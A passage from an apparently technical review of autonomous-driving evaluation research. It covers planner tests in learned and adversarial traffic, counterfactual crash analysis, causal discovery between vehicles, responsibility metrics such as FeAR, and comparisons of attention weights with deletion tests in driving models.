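Nearly all the scores fell when Hagedorn and colleagues tested 14 planners in the new traffic. Imitation policies dropped mainly in simple scenes, and rule-based planners in harder ones that required interaction. But many planners improved in lane changes and turns, where the other drivers could now make room. IDM traffic had therefore overstated the planners' overall performance while understating their ability to interact with other drivers. The planners trained in closed loop were the best and most stable.

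Hagedorn and colleagues ran a harder test on 30 lane-change scenes from interPlan, ten each in light, medium and dense traffic. The learned planners got abruptly worse once they reached their limits, while the rule-based ones still handled basic driving reasonably well. Thirty scenes is a small sample, but the result supports keeping a simple fallback, as Hart and Knoll did.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar experiment a month later and found that most learned planners improved. It used a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into plausible movements for the other cars. The table gives the scores on Test14-Hard, the set of scenes in which PDM had done worst.

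| Ego vehicle controlled by | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded human path | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| IDM | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| PDM | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM with a learned correction) | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| GC-PGP (imitation) | 42.80 | 46.13 |
| UrbanDriver (imitation) | 49.06 | 55.71 |
| RasterModel (imitation) | 52.44 | 51.12 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| DiffusionPlanner (imitation) | 68.83 | 75.70 |

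Peng and colleagues conclude that realistic traffic reveals learned planners' strengths in interacting with other drivers, but the recorded path's result in the first row suggests another explanation. That path cannot adapt to anyone, yet its score rose by 17 points, more than any planner's. The new traffic evidently moves much as the recorded traffic did, since only the cars that interact most strongly with the ego vehicle follow the diffusion model and all the others repeat their recorded movements. This favours any ego vehicle that drives like the recorded human, so imitation policies may have an advantage here, just as PDM has one in IDM traffic.

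nuPlan's scoring may explain another part of the disagreement. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) points out that some of the scoring rules compare the ego vehicle with the human recording. When the other cars react, following that recording becomes harder, and a planner can lose points for leaving it even if it drives well. This could account for some of the score drops that Hagedorn and colleagues found, but not for the increases in nuPlan-R. In both experiments, however, rule-based planners do worse in difficult scenes when IDM no longer controls the traffic.

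Neither experiment tests a policy among unusual drivers. To make runs repeatable, Hagedorn and colleagues had SMART always choose the most probable movement, so every simulated driver behaves typically. *ECoSim* (2026) offers a way to add unusual drivers by transferring one recorded driver's behaviour to a chosen vehicle in another scene, while the surrounding vehicles continue as the traffic model predicts. The behaviours include meandering, weaving across several lanes and making aggressive U-turns, which a constant acceleration cannot represent.

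### Drivers chosen to cause trouble

An unusual driver chosen at random may never come near the ego vehicle. Adversarial tests save time by choosing a driver who can create danger and changing that driver's behaviour until danger appears.

Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, start with a recorded scene that ended safely and look for the vehicle whose behaviour kept it safe. When two paths cross, each candidate gets the score

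s = v_rel / (Δt + 0.5)

where v_rel is its speed relative to the ego vehicle and Δt is the difference between their arrival times at the crossing point, in seconds. A car with a relative speed of 12 m/s that would arrive one second apart from the ego vehicle scores 12/1.5 = 8. If it would arrive 3.5 seconds apart, it scores 3. The method chooses the car with the highest score.

A diffusion model then generates new movements for the whole scene. As it refines them, the method steers the chosen car towards the crossing point and reduces the difference in arrival times to zero. A driver who waited in the recording now pulls out, and the other vehicles respond according to the model's learned traffic behaviour. The simulation lasts up to ten seconds, compared with one second in CPE.

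In 100 scenes from nuScenes, CounterScene produced collisions in 22.7% of cases over horizons of eight to ten seconds, compared with 12.3% for CCDiff, an earlier method that Jing and colleagues treat as the strongest competitor. Its vehicles' paths also stayed closer to the recording, at an average distance of 1.88 m compared with 2.09 m for CCDiff. Each method had 16 attempts at every scene and kept the most dangerous one, so these rates do not estimate how often such collisions would happen in traffic. CounterScene did not produce more collisions than CCDiff on nuPlan scenes at seven seconds, where both methods reached 40.2%.

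The timing of the other car mattered most. When Jing and colleagues removed the part of their method that gradually closes the gap in arrival times, the collision rate in a shorter test fell from 11.0% to 7.5% of scenes, while the paths remained about as realistic. The choice of car had less effect on collisions. Their rule for choosing it gave a rate of 11.0%, and a random choice gave 10.0%. But causing collisions with a randomly chosen car required moving the paths further from the recording, by an average of 1.02 m compared with 0.72 m for their rule.

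These results compare ways of generating dangerous traffic rather than driving policies. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) comes closer to testing a particular policy. A tester picks one car by hand to be the adversary, and a diffusion model drives it against any planner in nuPlan. The remaining cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

Adversarial drivers easily become unrealistic. *RCG* (2025) criticises two earlier methods, CAT and SEAL, for rewarding closeness to a collision or disruption of the ego vehicle so strongly that the adversary often stops resembling a real driver. A policy that fails only against a driver who is trying to hit it may still cope with ordinary bad drivers. *RCG* instead bases its changes on patterns in real crashes.

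### When the planned encounter never happens

Some adversarial tests need two runs. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) uses a recording of the first run to select a dangerous but physically plausible path for a nearby car, which follows that path in the second run. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly uses the ego vehicle's path from a first run as the target for the adversary. If the policy slows down in the second run, the adversary may pass harmlessly in front of it, and the policy appears to pass the test without having faced the intended danger.

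*Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that adapts while the policy drives. A central program, the orchestrator, controls all the other vehicles. At each step it checks that one of them is on course to collide with the ego vehicle and can still physically reach the conflict point. It also checks that no third vehicle will get in the way and that the background cars will not hit each other. If any condition fails, the orchestrator changes a vehicle's speed or route, or picks another vehicle to create the conflict. For example, if the ego vehicle approaches a left turn late, the oncoming car can slow down or a car further back can take its place.

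Rong and colleagues compared the orchestrator with three existing methods in six kinds of encounter in CARLA, including a car that runs a red light, a cut-in and an oncoming car during overtaking. The ego vehicle followed either an assertive or a conservative version of IDM. Each method could produce each kind of encounter up to three times, for a maximum of 18. Averaged over the two versions of IDM, the orchestrator produced all 18 encounters. LASER, which uses a language model to direct the actors, produced 13.5. OSC2Runner, which follows a script with fixed triggers, and ProSim, which uses learned drivers, produced 10 each. The comparison used only rule-based ego policies, so it doesn't show that the orchestrator is equally reliable around a learned one.

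Rong and colleagues record separately whether the intended encounter occurred and whether the policy failed. In an invented example, a policy collides in 10 of 100 test drives, which looks like a failure rate of 10%. If the other car arrived at the right moment in only 40 of the drives, and all ten collisions happened in those 40, the policy failed in 25% of the drives where the intended encounter occurred.

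Because the orchestrator adjusts the other cars to each policy, two policies tested for the same encounter do not face the same traffic. If a cautious policy slows down to let an oncoming car pass, that car may slow down too. The orchestrator's conditions do not guarantee that the ego vehicle can avoid a collision, so a collision does not necessarily mean that the policy made a mistake.

### Could the policy have avoided the crash?

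CPE has the same weakness, since a car that accelerates without regard to its surroundings may hit the ego vehicle from behind no matter what the policy does. *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing* (2023) treats a test as meaningful only if the ego vehicle has at least one safe manoeuvre. It lists possible manoeuvres, such as continuing straight ahead or changing to the left or right lane, and counts how many avoid a collision. Fewer safe options make a harder test. FREA, which *XMind* (2026) describes briefly, estimates which movements are feasible for the ego vehicle and restricts the adversary accordingly.

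Another approach is to wait for a crash and then test whether it was avoidable. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, did this at simulated junctions without traffic lights. They used reinforcement learning to train a set of policies to control the other cars, chosen to drive competently but differently from each other. The planner under test was a version of IDM adapted for junctions.

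After a collision, one method rewinds the simulation by the length of a human reaction time and reruns it with a changed ego policy. With a reaction time of one second and steps of 0.2 seconds, a crash at step 80 leads to a rerun from step 75. The other drivers keep their policies but react to what the ego vehicle now does.

Nishiyama and colleagues make two kinds of change. In one, they search for different settings of the same planner that would have avoided the crash, which gives its designers a direct hint about what to adjust. In the other, a separate safe policy takes over. From many simulations, it has learned a threat value for each action *a* in a situation *U*:

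threat(U, a) = P(failure | take action a, then follow a baseline policy)

At every step, it chooses the action with the lowest threat. Braking as hard as possible would be simpler but could cause a rear-end collision.

A successful second run proves that the crash was avoidable in the simulation, but a failed one doesn't prove that it was unavoidable, because a better driver might have found an escape that the safe policy missed. The result also depends on how far the simulation is rewound. A policy that approaches a junction too fast may have no way out in the last second, even though it could easily have slowed down three seconds earlier. With a one-second rewind, the method would classify such a crash as unavoidable. Waymo's comparison after the Santa Monica collision raises the same issue.

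Rewinding comes closer to Pearl's full counterfactual than CPE does, because it starts from a crash that happened. Nishiyama and colleagues used a deterministic simulator with known policies, so they had no hidden factors to infer. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) stresses that real driving cannot be rerun this way, because each situation has only one recorded outcome.

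Many current policies and traffic models choose their actions partly at random, so a second run can end differently even with the same drivers. *CounterPlay* (2026) reruns failed drives with a different driving style for the ego vehicle. It restores the simulator's state and every driver's memory, then uses the same random numbers in each run. Tests that replace other drivers need the same precaution, because new random numbers alone can prevent a crash.

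## How can one find out which vehicle caused another to act?

In a simulator, the direct way to find out who depends on whom is to replace one driver and rerun the scene. Hart and Knoll's influence heatmap shows the result for every pair of vehicles. A recording of real traffic can't be rerun this way. If a car brakes and the car behind it brakes a second later, the second driver may have reacted to the first car, or both drivers may have reacted to the same speed limit sign. Causal discovery means working out from data or experiments which decisions affect which others.

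### Why recorded speeds are not enough

Most methods of causal discovery for this kind of data look for patterns in time series, such as each vehicle's speed or acceleration. Howard and Kunze (2023), in *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, use three of them for comparison:

- Granger causality is the prediction test that Samsami and colleagues used to choose inputs for their speed predictor, here applied to the cars' accelerations.
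- DYNOTEARS fits a single set of linear equations to all the vehicles and keeps the links that explain the data best.
- TiMINo fits equations too, but accepts a set of causes only if what the equations leave unexplained is statistically independent of those causes.

These methods work best when an influence lasts for the whole recording and is often visible. In traffic, a car may follow another for eight seconds, change lanes and never be affected by it again. A 20-second recording with ten measurements a second has 200 measurements per car, but if the leader brakes only once, it contains only one example of the follower's response. Most of the other measurements show two cars travelling at steady speeds, as two unconnected cars would. In an earlier comparison on two sets of real recordings and one synthetic set, Howard and Kunze found that such methods performed poorly for these reasons.

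An experiment would give a clearer answer, but researchers can't make a car brake hard on a public motorway to see which vehicles react. Howard and Kunze therefore run the experiment in a simulation that starts from the recorded scene.

### Turning acceleration into decisions

Their method first reduces each car's continuous record to a few decisions. It assumes that a driver chooses a target speed and a time by which to reach it, then accelerates or brakes accordingly. The method finds these decisions as follows:

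1. Mark every moment when acceleration or braking rises above 0.2 m/s² as a possible start. The beginning of the recording also counts.
2. Mark every moment when it falls back below that level as a possible end. The end of the recording also counts.
3. Pair a start with the next possible end. If the speed changes by at least 1 m/s over at least one second, record a decision. If not, try a later end.
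4. Continue from the next possible start after that decision, since a driver can pursue only one target speed at a time.

A driver who brakes from 30 to 20 m/s over five seconds has made one decision, to reach 20 m/s in that time. Half a second of braking at 0.5 m/s² changes the speed by only 0.25 m/s, so it doesn't count as a decision by itself.

The method then pairs each driver's decision with every later decision by another driver. The earlier decision is the suspected cause and the later one the suspected effect.

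### Four versions of the same scene

For each pair of decisions, the simulator runs the scene with both, with only the suspected cause, with only the suspected effect, and with neither. The simplest test is whether the two cars collide after the time of the suspected effect.

In an invented example, two cars travel at 30 m/s with a 20 m gap between them. The leader brakes at 2 m/s² until it reaches 20 m/s, and the follower does the same one second later.

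| Leader brakes | Follower brakes | Gap between the cars | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Shrinks to 10 m | No |
| Yes | No | Closes after about 4.5 seconds | Yes |
| No | Yes | Grows | No |
| No | No | Stays at 20 m | No |

The follower collides only if the leader brakes and the follower does not, so the leader's braking forced the follower to brake. Howard and Kunze call this relationship an active link.

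In a passive link, the cause makes the effect possible but not necessary. Suppose a leader and a follower are both travelling at 20 m/s, then the leader speeds up to 30 m/s and the follower soon does the same. The follower could safely have stayed at 20 m/s, but it would have hit the leader if it had sped up alone.

Two other patterns do not count as links. One is the facilitating case, in which the cars would collide without the suspected cause, whether or not the follower acted. For example, a slow car might speed up to escape a much faster one behind it, whose driver then eases off slightly. If the slow car had not sped up, the cars would have crashed even if the driver behind had eased off. The simulation therefore can't show whether the decision to ease off depended on the slow car speeding up.

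In the mutual case, the follower has to act whatever the leader decides. For example, if the leader is already much slower and then brakes a little more, the follower would have had to brake even without that extra braking.

Two decisions are linked if the cars avoid a collision when both happen and when neither does, but collide in at least one of the two cases where only one happens.

The rule can miss a cautious driver's reaction. If the gap in the braking example were 60 m, a follower who did nothing would hit the leader only after 8.5 seconds. The simulation lasts only as long as the recording, so if the recording ended after eight seconds, the simulation would end before the collision. The test would then find no link, even though the follower may well have braked because the leader did.

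### Using rewards instead of collisions

Howard and Kunze also tried a test that takes account of near misses and lost speed. It gives the affected driver a reward at each moment:

R = (1 − e^(−τ)) · (1 − 0.5·e^(−0.1·v))

Here τ is the time to collision in seconds and v is the speed in m/s. After a collision, the reward is 0. (The published definition has this last part the wrong way round, presumably by mistake.) If M is the lowest reward after the follower's decision in each version of the scene, the score for a possible link is

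δR = [M(both) − M(cause only)] + [M(neither) − M(effect only)]

The first bracket measures how much the follower gains by braking when the leader brakes, and the second how much the follower loses by braking when the leader does not. In the example with the 20 m gap, the score is (0.93 − 0) + (0.98 − 0.93) = 0.98. A link counts as present if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Howard and Kunze tried thresholds from 0.01 to 1.

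A hybrid test accepts a link if either the collision test or the reward test finds one, unless the collisions follow the facilitating or mutual pattern.

### Results on German motorways

Howard and Kunze applied the tests to 3,396 scenes from High-D, a collection of recordings from German motorways. Each scene has two cars driving in convoy and an independent vehicle in another lane. The only correct answer is a causal link from the lead car to the follower.

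They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of true links that were found. A perfect score is 1. The collision test reached 0.649, the hybrid 0.643 and the reward test 0.514. DYNOTEARS, the best of the time-series methods, scored about 0.2 below the collision test and the hybrid. Deciding each of the six possible links by tossing a coin would give about 0.25.

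The reward test evidently added nothing useful. The hybrid did best at a threshold of 1, where the reward test accepts the fewest links and would reject even the clear one in the braking example, which scored 0.98. Howard and Kunze still think rewards could capture a wider range of motives, perhaps if a model learned the rewards from data.

The comparison somewhat favours the simulation. The time-series methods received only speeds or accelerations, while the simulation also used the vehicles' positions and a model of how they move and collide. Using this extra information is a legitimate advantage of the simulation, but the result does not show which method would do better if both had the same information.

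A bigger problem is that Howard and Kunze based the correct answers on how they selected the scenes. They looked for convoys with a large enough change in relative speed and assumed that the follower was responding to the leader, but some followers may have been responding to something else. A rule that always draws a link from the car in front to the car behind in the same lane would score a perfect 1 on these scenes without analysing any behaviour.

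The scenes are also very simple, with one convoy on a straight road. At a junction, a driver might respond to any of several vehicles, often by steering rather than changing speed. The method depends on its assumptions about how drivers decide, and the results do not separate errors in finding decisions from errors in linking them. Howard and Kunze list longer convoys, overtaking and merging as the next things to test.

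The method took 3.16 seconds per scene on average, compared with 0.407 seconds for DYNOTEARS. The scenes last about 10 to 30 seconds, so Howard and Kunze considered the method fast enough to run while a car is driving. But they had not worked out how a car should use the links the method finds, so for the time being they saw it as a tool for analysing past events, such as accidents.

### Simulated scenes with known links

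A simulator can avoid uncertain answers because its designers decide which vehicles influence each other. *CausalCity* (McDuff, Song and colleagues, 2021) presents one built for this purpose. The user specifies where each vehicle starts and gives it a list of actions, such as turning left at the next junction. The simulator handles details such as braking for other vehicles and stopping at traffic lights.

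McDuff and colleagues used this simulator to make 5,000 realistic scenes, and made another 5,000 with simplified traffic. Some vehicles are paired as leader and follower, and the task is to identify these pairs from their movements. In the simplified scenes, every vehicle moves at the same constant speed and each follower stays exactly 30 pixels behind its leader. In the realistic scenes, a follower may catch up with its leader at a red light or fall behind if the light turns red after the leader passes.

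Two neural-network methods, NRI and V-CDN, generally identified the pairs less accurately in the realistic scenes. Traffic lights are one likely reason, because they make unrelated cars stop and start together. The methods also did worse as the number of vehicles rose from 4 to 12, and better when more of the vehicles belonged to a pair.

But two cars can be linked in these scenes without one responding to the other. McDuff and colleagues create a linked pair by giving two cars the same list of actions and starting one ahead of the other. If someone made the leader turn off early, the follower would still carry out its own list. A car that brakes for an unrelated car ahead is responding to it, yet the two do not count as linked. A method that correctly detected which cars were reacting to which could therefore get a poor score.

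Rerunning scenes in the simulator is a better way to establish the links. A researcher could restart the same scene with one vehicle behaving differently, and label two vehicles as linked only if changing one changes the other. McDuff and colleagues suggest such reruns for testing counterfactual reasoning, but they did not use them to define the links in their two sets.

### Explaining an automated vehicle's decision

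Howard and Kunze have to assume how human drivers make decisions, but engineers can rerun an automated vehicle's actual decision-making software. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* with a system called CEMA, which answers questions such as "Why did you change lanes?"

They tested CEMA with IGP2, a planner that predicts where nearby vehicles are going and then searches for a good sequence of manoeuvres. CEMA explains one of its decisions in four steps:

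1. Return the traffic to a moment before the decision.
2. Simulate 100 ways in which the situation could have continued. In each one, every other vehicle gets a destination and a path drawn at random from IGP2's predictions, and IGP2 plans the ego vehicle's response.
3. Record whether the ego vehicle made the same decision in each simulation.
4. Find out what distinguishes the simulations in which it did from those in which it did not.

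CEMA gives two kinds of explanation. One is the purpose of a decision, which it finds by comparing average outcomes, such as travel time, comfort and collisions, with and without that decision. If the ego vehicle reached its destination after 18 seconds on average when it changed lanes and 20 seconds when it did not, saving time would be a likely purpose.

To find out which other vehicles mattered, CEMA describes their behaviour with yes-or-no features, such as whether a vehicle slowed down or turned right. A logistic regression then gives each feature a weight according to how well it predicts the ego vehicle's decision. CEMA does this separately for the periods before and after the decision starts. If the two periods were combined, a car that was faster than the ego vehicle at first and slower later might seem to have had no effect.

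In one of four test scenarios, another car moved in front of the ego vehicle and slowed down to turn right, and the ego vehicle changed lanes. CEMA identified saving time as the main purpose of the lane change and the other car's slowing as a main cause. The other three involved turning at a junction, entering a roundabout and merging into a gap that another driver had left.

In all four scenes, CEMA's explanations agreed with experts' explanations. When Gyevnar and colleagues enlarged the lane-change scene to 20 vehicles, CEMA still found the same main causes among 180 features, most of them irrelevant. The results also changed little when they used fewer simulations or made the predictions of other vehicles less accurate.

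These results are encouraging, but four scenarios are a small test. The expert explanations are a reasonable guide to what IGP2 was doing, but they are not independent. They come from the earlier paper that introduced IGP2, which shares an author with the CEMA paper.

CEMA's explanations also rely on correlation. Because it draws the other vehicles' destinations and paths at random, the simulations resemble a randomised experiment. If the ego vehicle changes lanes mainly when the other car is heading for a right turn, the turn probably influences the decision. But one of CEMA's features, whether another vehicle is slower than the ego vehicle, can be a result of the decision as well as a cause, because the ego vehicle may speed up when it changes lanes. CEMA's explanation to its simulated passenger was that changing lanes would save time because the other car "will be slower than us", which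 may partly reflect this problem. Whether the other car itself braked is clearer evidence.

Gyevnar and colleagues also tested how people responded to the explanations. First, 54 people watched animated videos of the four scenarios and wrote explanations of what the automated vehicle did. Another 200 people then rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, a difference that could be due to chance. When nothing indicated which explanations came from CEMA, the difference was 0.22 points and statistically significant.

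People who had read the explanations also rated their trust in automated vehicles slightly higher, by 0.11 points. They had read both kinds, so the increase cannot be attributed to CEMA alone. The ratings also do not establish that an explanation is true, since the participants had only seen a video and could not check what had influenced the planner.

### How far one vehicle restricts another

The four-world test and CEMA both look for the causes of a driver's action. But a vehicle can also affect a driver who does nothing in response. If a car pulls up alongside a driver on a motorway, the driver can no longer move into that car's lane, even if they had no plans to.

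George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, measure this kind of restriction. They call the measure FeAR, and it counts the actions that a driver could take without a collision. For the effect of vehicle i on vehicle j, the formula is

FeAR(i, j) = (n_default − n_actual) / n_default

where n_actual is the number of safe actions open to j given what i did, and n_default is the number there would have been if i had made a default move. All the other vehicles act as they actually did. A positive value means that i restricted j, and a negative value means that i gave j more room. The result always lies between −1 and 1.

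In one example, two vehicles are in a single lane on a grid, and the default is to stay put. The front vehicle has six safe moves if the rear one stays put and five if the rear one moves one square forward, so the rear vehicle's effect on the front one is (6 − 5)/6, or about 0.17. When the front vehicle moves one square forward, it increases the rear one's safe moves from four to five, so its effect on the rear one is (4 − 5)/4 = −0.25.

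These values depend on the choice of default. If vehicles move two squares forward by default, the front vehicle would normally have only four safe moves. The same one-square move by the rear vehicle then leaves the front vehicle with more options than expected, and the effect changes from 0.17 to −0.25. Depending on a default makes sense for judging behaviour, because stopping is normal in a car park but not on a motorway. But people who agree on everything that happened can still disagree about whether one car restricted another, because they assume different defaults.

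Because real vehicles don't move in squares, *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to continuous accelerations. This version measures how much of the range of possible accelerations is safe over a short period, rather than counting safe moves. In most of the paper's examples, the default is to continue at the same speed in the same direction.

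A simplified calculation, using only accelerations along the lane, works for the earlier braking example. The follower can choose any constant acceleration between −6 and +2 m/s² for the next five seconds. If the leader continues at 30 m/s, the follower avoids a collision by accelerating at no more than 1.6 m/s², which leaves a safe range of 7.6 m/s². If the leader brakes at 2 m/s², the follower has to brake at 0.4 m/s² or more, and the safe range shrinks to 5.6 m/s². The leader's effect is (7.6 − 5.6)/7.6, or about 0.26. It would be the same if the follower failed to brake and crashed, because the calculation depends only on which accelerations would have avoided a collision.

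Slowing down can also restrict a vehicle on a crossing path. In one of the 2025 examples, a vehicle that slowed down while crossing another's path had an effect of 0.1 because it stayed in the way longer. When it sped up and cleared the path sooner, its effect was −0.2. A measure that treated every acceleration as aggressive would get this case wrong.

George and colleagues distinguish causal responsibility, which the measure describes, from blame, which also depends on what a driver knew and intended. In one example, a vehicle speeds up and collides with a vehicle ahead that is slowing down slightly. The rear vehicle's effect on the front one is 0.5, and the front vehicle's effect on the rear one is 0.2. These values could help an investigator see how each vehicle limited the other's options, but they could not establish who was at fault.

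So far, the evidence for the measure consists of constructed examples. The continuous version treats vehicles as points that can accelerate in any direction, but a real car can't move sideways without also moving forwards or backwards, so the measure may count escape routes that no driver could use. The calculation is also too slow for a car to use while driving. The measure can also give zero for each of two vehicles that block a third together. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* by measuring the effect of groups.

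## Which road users does a driving model actually respond to?

A learned policy can fail to respond to a vehicle that restricts the ego vehicle's options, and it can respond to one that doesn't. Researchers can find out which road users a trained model responds to by changing its input. A deletion test removes one road user from the input, keeps everything else the same, and measures how much the output changes.

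For a model f, a scene x and a road user i, the result is

D(i) = distance between f(x) and f(x without i)

Suppose a policy plans to be 5, 10, 15 and 20 m down the road at the next four time steps. When we delete one car, it plans to be at 6, 12, 18 and 24 m. The planned positions differ by 1, 2, 3 and 4 m, so D for that car is the average, 2.5 m.

A deletion test can reveal causal confusion. In the earlier example with two lanes at a traffic light, one policy had learned to set off when the neighbouring car did. If we delete that car just after the light turns green, a policy that follows the light still goes, while one that follows the neighbour waits. The test requires only a second run of the model, with no simulation of what happens next. It shows only what the model uses, and deciding whether the model should use it requires a separate judgement.

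### What attention weights measure

Many driving networks have attention layers, which combine information about all the road users by giving each one a weight. These weights may not show which road users mattered to a decision, but they are easy to interpret that way because the network already computes them for every decision.

*Interpreting autonomous driving agents with attention based architecture* (Dahra, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines a small policy of this kind. The policy drives through a simulated junction without traffic lights, in a scene with 15 vehicles where the others follow IDM. At each step it slows down, speeds up or does neither. It was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded driving at full speed and penalized collisions.

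The network computes a list of numbers called a query for the ego vehicle, and two lists called a key and a value for every vehicle. The weight of vehicle i depends on how well its key kᵢ matches the query q:

wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

output = Σ wᵢ·vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value and d is the length of the key. The weights sum to 1. The network runs four of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel.

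All four heads gave weight to the ego vehicle at every step, and the weights of the other vehicles rose as those vehicles approached the junction. Dahra also estimated how much each input number contributed to the output, averaged over 30 drives. Other than whether a vehicle was present, position and heading contributed most.

The slowdown looks sensible, but it doesn't show which vehicle caused it. Dahra marks the claim that the policy reacts to nearby vehicles as unverified, and did not test it by removing any vehicle from the scene.

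The check is necessary because deleting a road user with a large weight can leave the output unchanged. Suppose a head gives the ego vehicle a weight of 0.3, a car 0.6 and a van 0.1. Their values, each reduced to a single number that favours slowing down, are 0, 2 and 8, so the output is 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.0. If we delete the car, the remaining weights grow to 0.75 and 0.25 so that they sum to 1 again, and the output is still 0.25 × 8 = 2.0. If we delete the van, which has only a sixth of the car's weight, the output falls to 1.33.

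In general, deleting a road user changes the output of such a head by its weight times the difference between its value and the weighted average of the others' values, so the weight alone does not determine the effect. Larger networks also stack many attention layers, so information about one car can reach the output through the numbers that describe another.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, compared attention with deletion in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They used PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of nearby objects and learned by imitating a rule-based driver. For each object, they measured how much its deletion changed the planned speed (Δv) and the planned path (ADE, the average distance between corresponding points), and calculated

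R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m)

An object is relevant if R is greater than 1. The two divisors allow for noise in PlanT's output, which changes slightly when the same objects appear in a different order. Of those changes, 99% are below 2.0 m/s and 1.5 m.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez then tried to find the relevant objects from attention alone. They ranked the objects by attention and flagged those above the first large drop. The table shows results for attention weights summed over all layers and heads. The first two columns use a lenient definition of a large drop, which finds the most objects, and the last uses a strict one, which raises the fewest false alarms.

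| Road | Relevant objects found, when there was one | Relevant objects found, when there were two | Flagged objects that were relevant, when attention flagged one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane each way, straight | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| One lane each way, junction | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, junction | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

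When two objects were relevant, attention typically identified only one. In one junction scene, it identified the car directly ahead, which was leaving the junction and did not affect the plan, but missed a vehicle crossing the ego vehicle's path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT attends to the car ahead because the driver it imitated used IDM, whose formula includes only that car.

The high threshold for relevance probably makes attention look somewhat worse than it is. A car whose deletion changes the planned speed by 1.8 m/s counts as irrelevant, so some of the false alarms may be cars with a real but moderate effect. The threshold can't explain why attention missed half of the relevant objects in scenes that had two of them.

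Attention can be high even on parts of an image that contain no road users. *Discrete-WAM* (2026) describes a camera-based policy with steadily high attention on the sky. The paper interprets this mainly as an attention sink, a place where a network puts attention weight that isn't needed elsewhere, and does not conclude that the sky affects the driving.

### Deleting the road users that people considered irrelevant

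Whether a model's response to deleting a road user is a mistake depends on whether that road user mattered. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people watch each 20-second scene from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and mark every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. The labelers were told to mark any road user they were unsure about, and a road user counted as causal if at least one labeler marked it.

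On average, only 13% of the road users in a scene were causal. Their average distance from the recording vehicle was 28.4 m, compared with 49.4 m for all road users.

Roelofs and colleagues then deleted the non-causal road users and tested six versions of three forecasting models, MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer. The models forecast where the recording vehicle will go, which is close to what an imitation policy does when it plans, but they don't control a car.

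Each model proposes six paths, and its error, minADE, is the average distance between the actual path and the closest proposal. Deleting the non-causal road users changed this error by 25% to 38%, depending on the model.

That figure is the average size of the change in error per scene, whether the error rose or fell. For example, if the error rises from 0.4 to 0.5 m in one scene and falls from 0.4 to 0.3 m in another, the average error stays at 0.4 m, but the average change is 0.1 m, or 25%. The deletions changed the forecasts much more than they worsened them. The average error of the six models rose by only about 2% to 8%, and MultiPath++'s forecast improved in 43% of scenes.

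Different forecasts are still a problem, because the labellers judged that nothing relevant had changed. The error changed little in most scenes, but in some it changed by more than a metre. In one of the worst cases, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road.

Other deletions help to explain the result. Averaged over the six models, the error changed by

- 0.145 m without the causal road users
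- 0.131 m without the non-causal ones
- 0.089 m without those that stood still, such as parked cars
- 0.051 m without a random selection of non-causal road users, equal in number to the causal ones in that scene.

The first two figures are close only because there are so many more non-causal road users. When the number of deletions is the same, removing causal road users has almost three times the effect, so the models respond differently to the two groups. A scene left nearly empty by deletions may also be unlike anything in the training data. Some models apparently use parked and distant cars to locate the road, although they receive a detailed map, so deleting those cars would remove information about the road as well as traffic.

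More training data made the forecasts more accurate and more stable. With 10% of the data, the error was 1.222 m and the average change after deletion was 37.0% of that error. With all the data, the error fell to 0.900 m and the average change fell to 25.1% of the error.

Random deletions during training also helped, but less clearly. Roelofs and colleagues gave each stationary road user that the model did not have to forecast a 10% chance of being deleted from a training scene. This reduced the error from 0.900 to 0.819 m and the change from 25.1% to 22.3%. In a separate experiment, they used the human labels to delete only non-causal road users, again with a 10% chance. The error fell from 0.395 to 0.373 m, but the change fell only from 38.0% to 37.0% of the error. This effect may have been so small because only about 30,000 of the training scenes had labels.

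### The reply: indirect influence is harder

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, object to both the labels and the deletions in this experiment.

The labels leave out indirect influence. If the ego vehicle was behind a queue of five cars, annotators were instructed to mark only the car directly ahead, even though the ego vehicle would eventually have to slow down if the first car braked. The other four cars count as non-causal, so the test deletes them. The remaining car would probably speed up with a clear road ahead, and the ego vehicle could follow. A model that forecasts this is right, but the test compares its forecast with the recording, in which the queue was still there.

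The other objection is that people judged road users one at a time, while the test removes them together. Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds with ORCA, a set of rules for how pedestrians avoid each other. Removing more than two of a pedestrian's neighbours at once often changed that pedestrian's course, although removing any one of them alone had made no difference.

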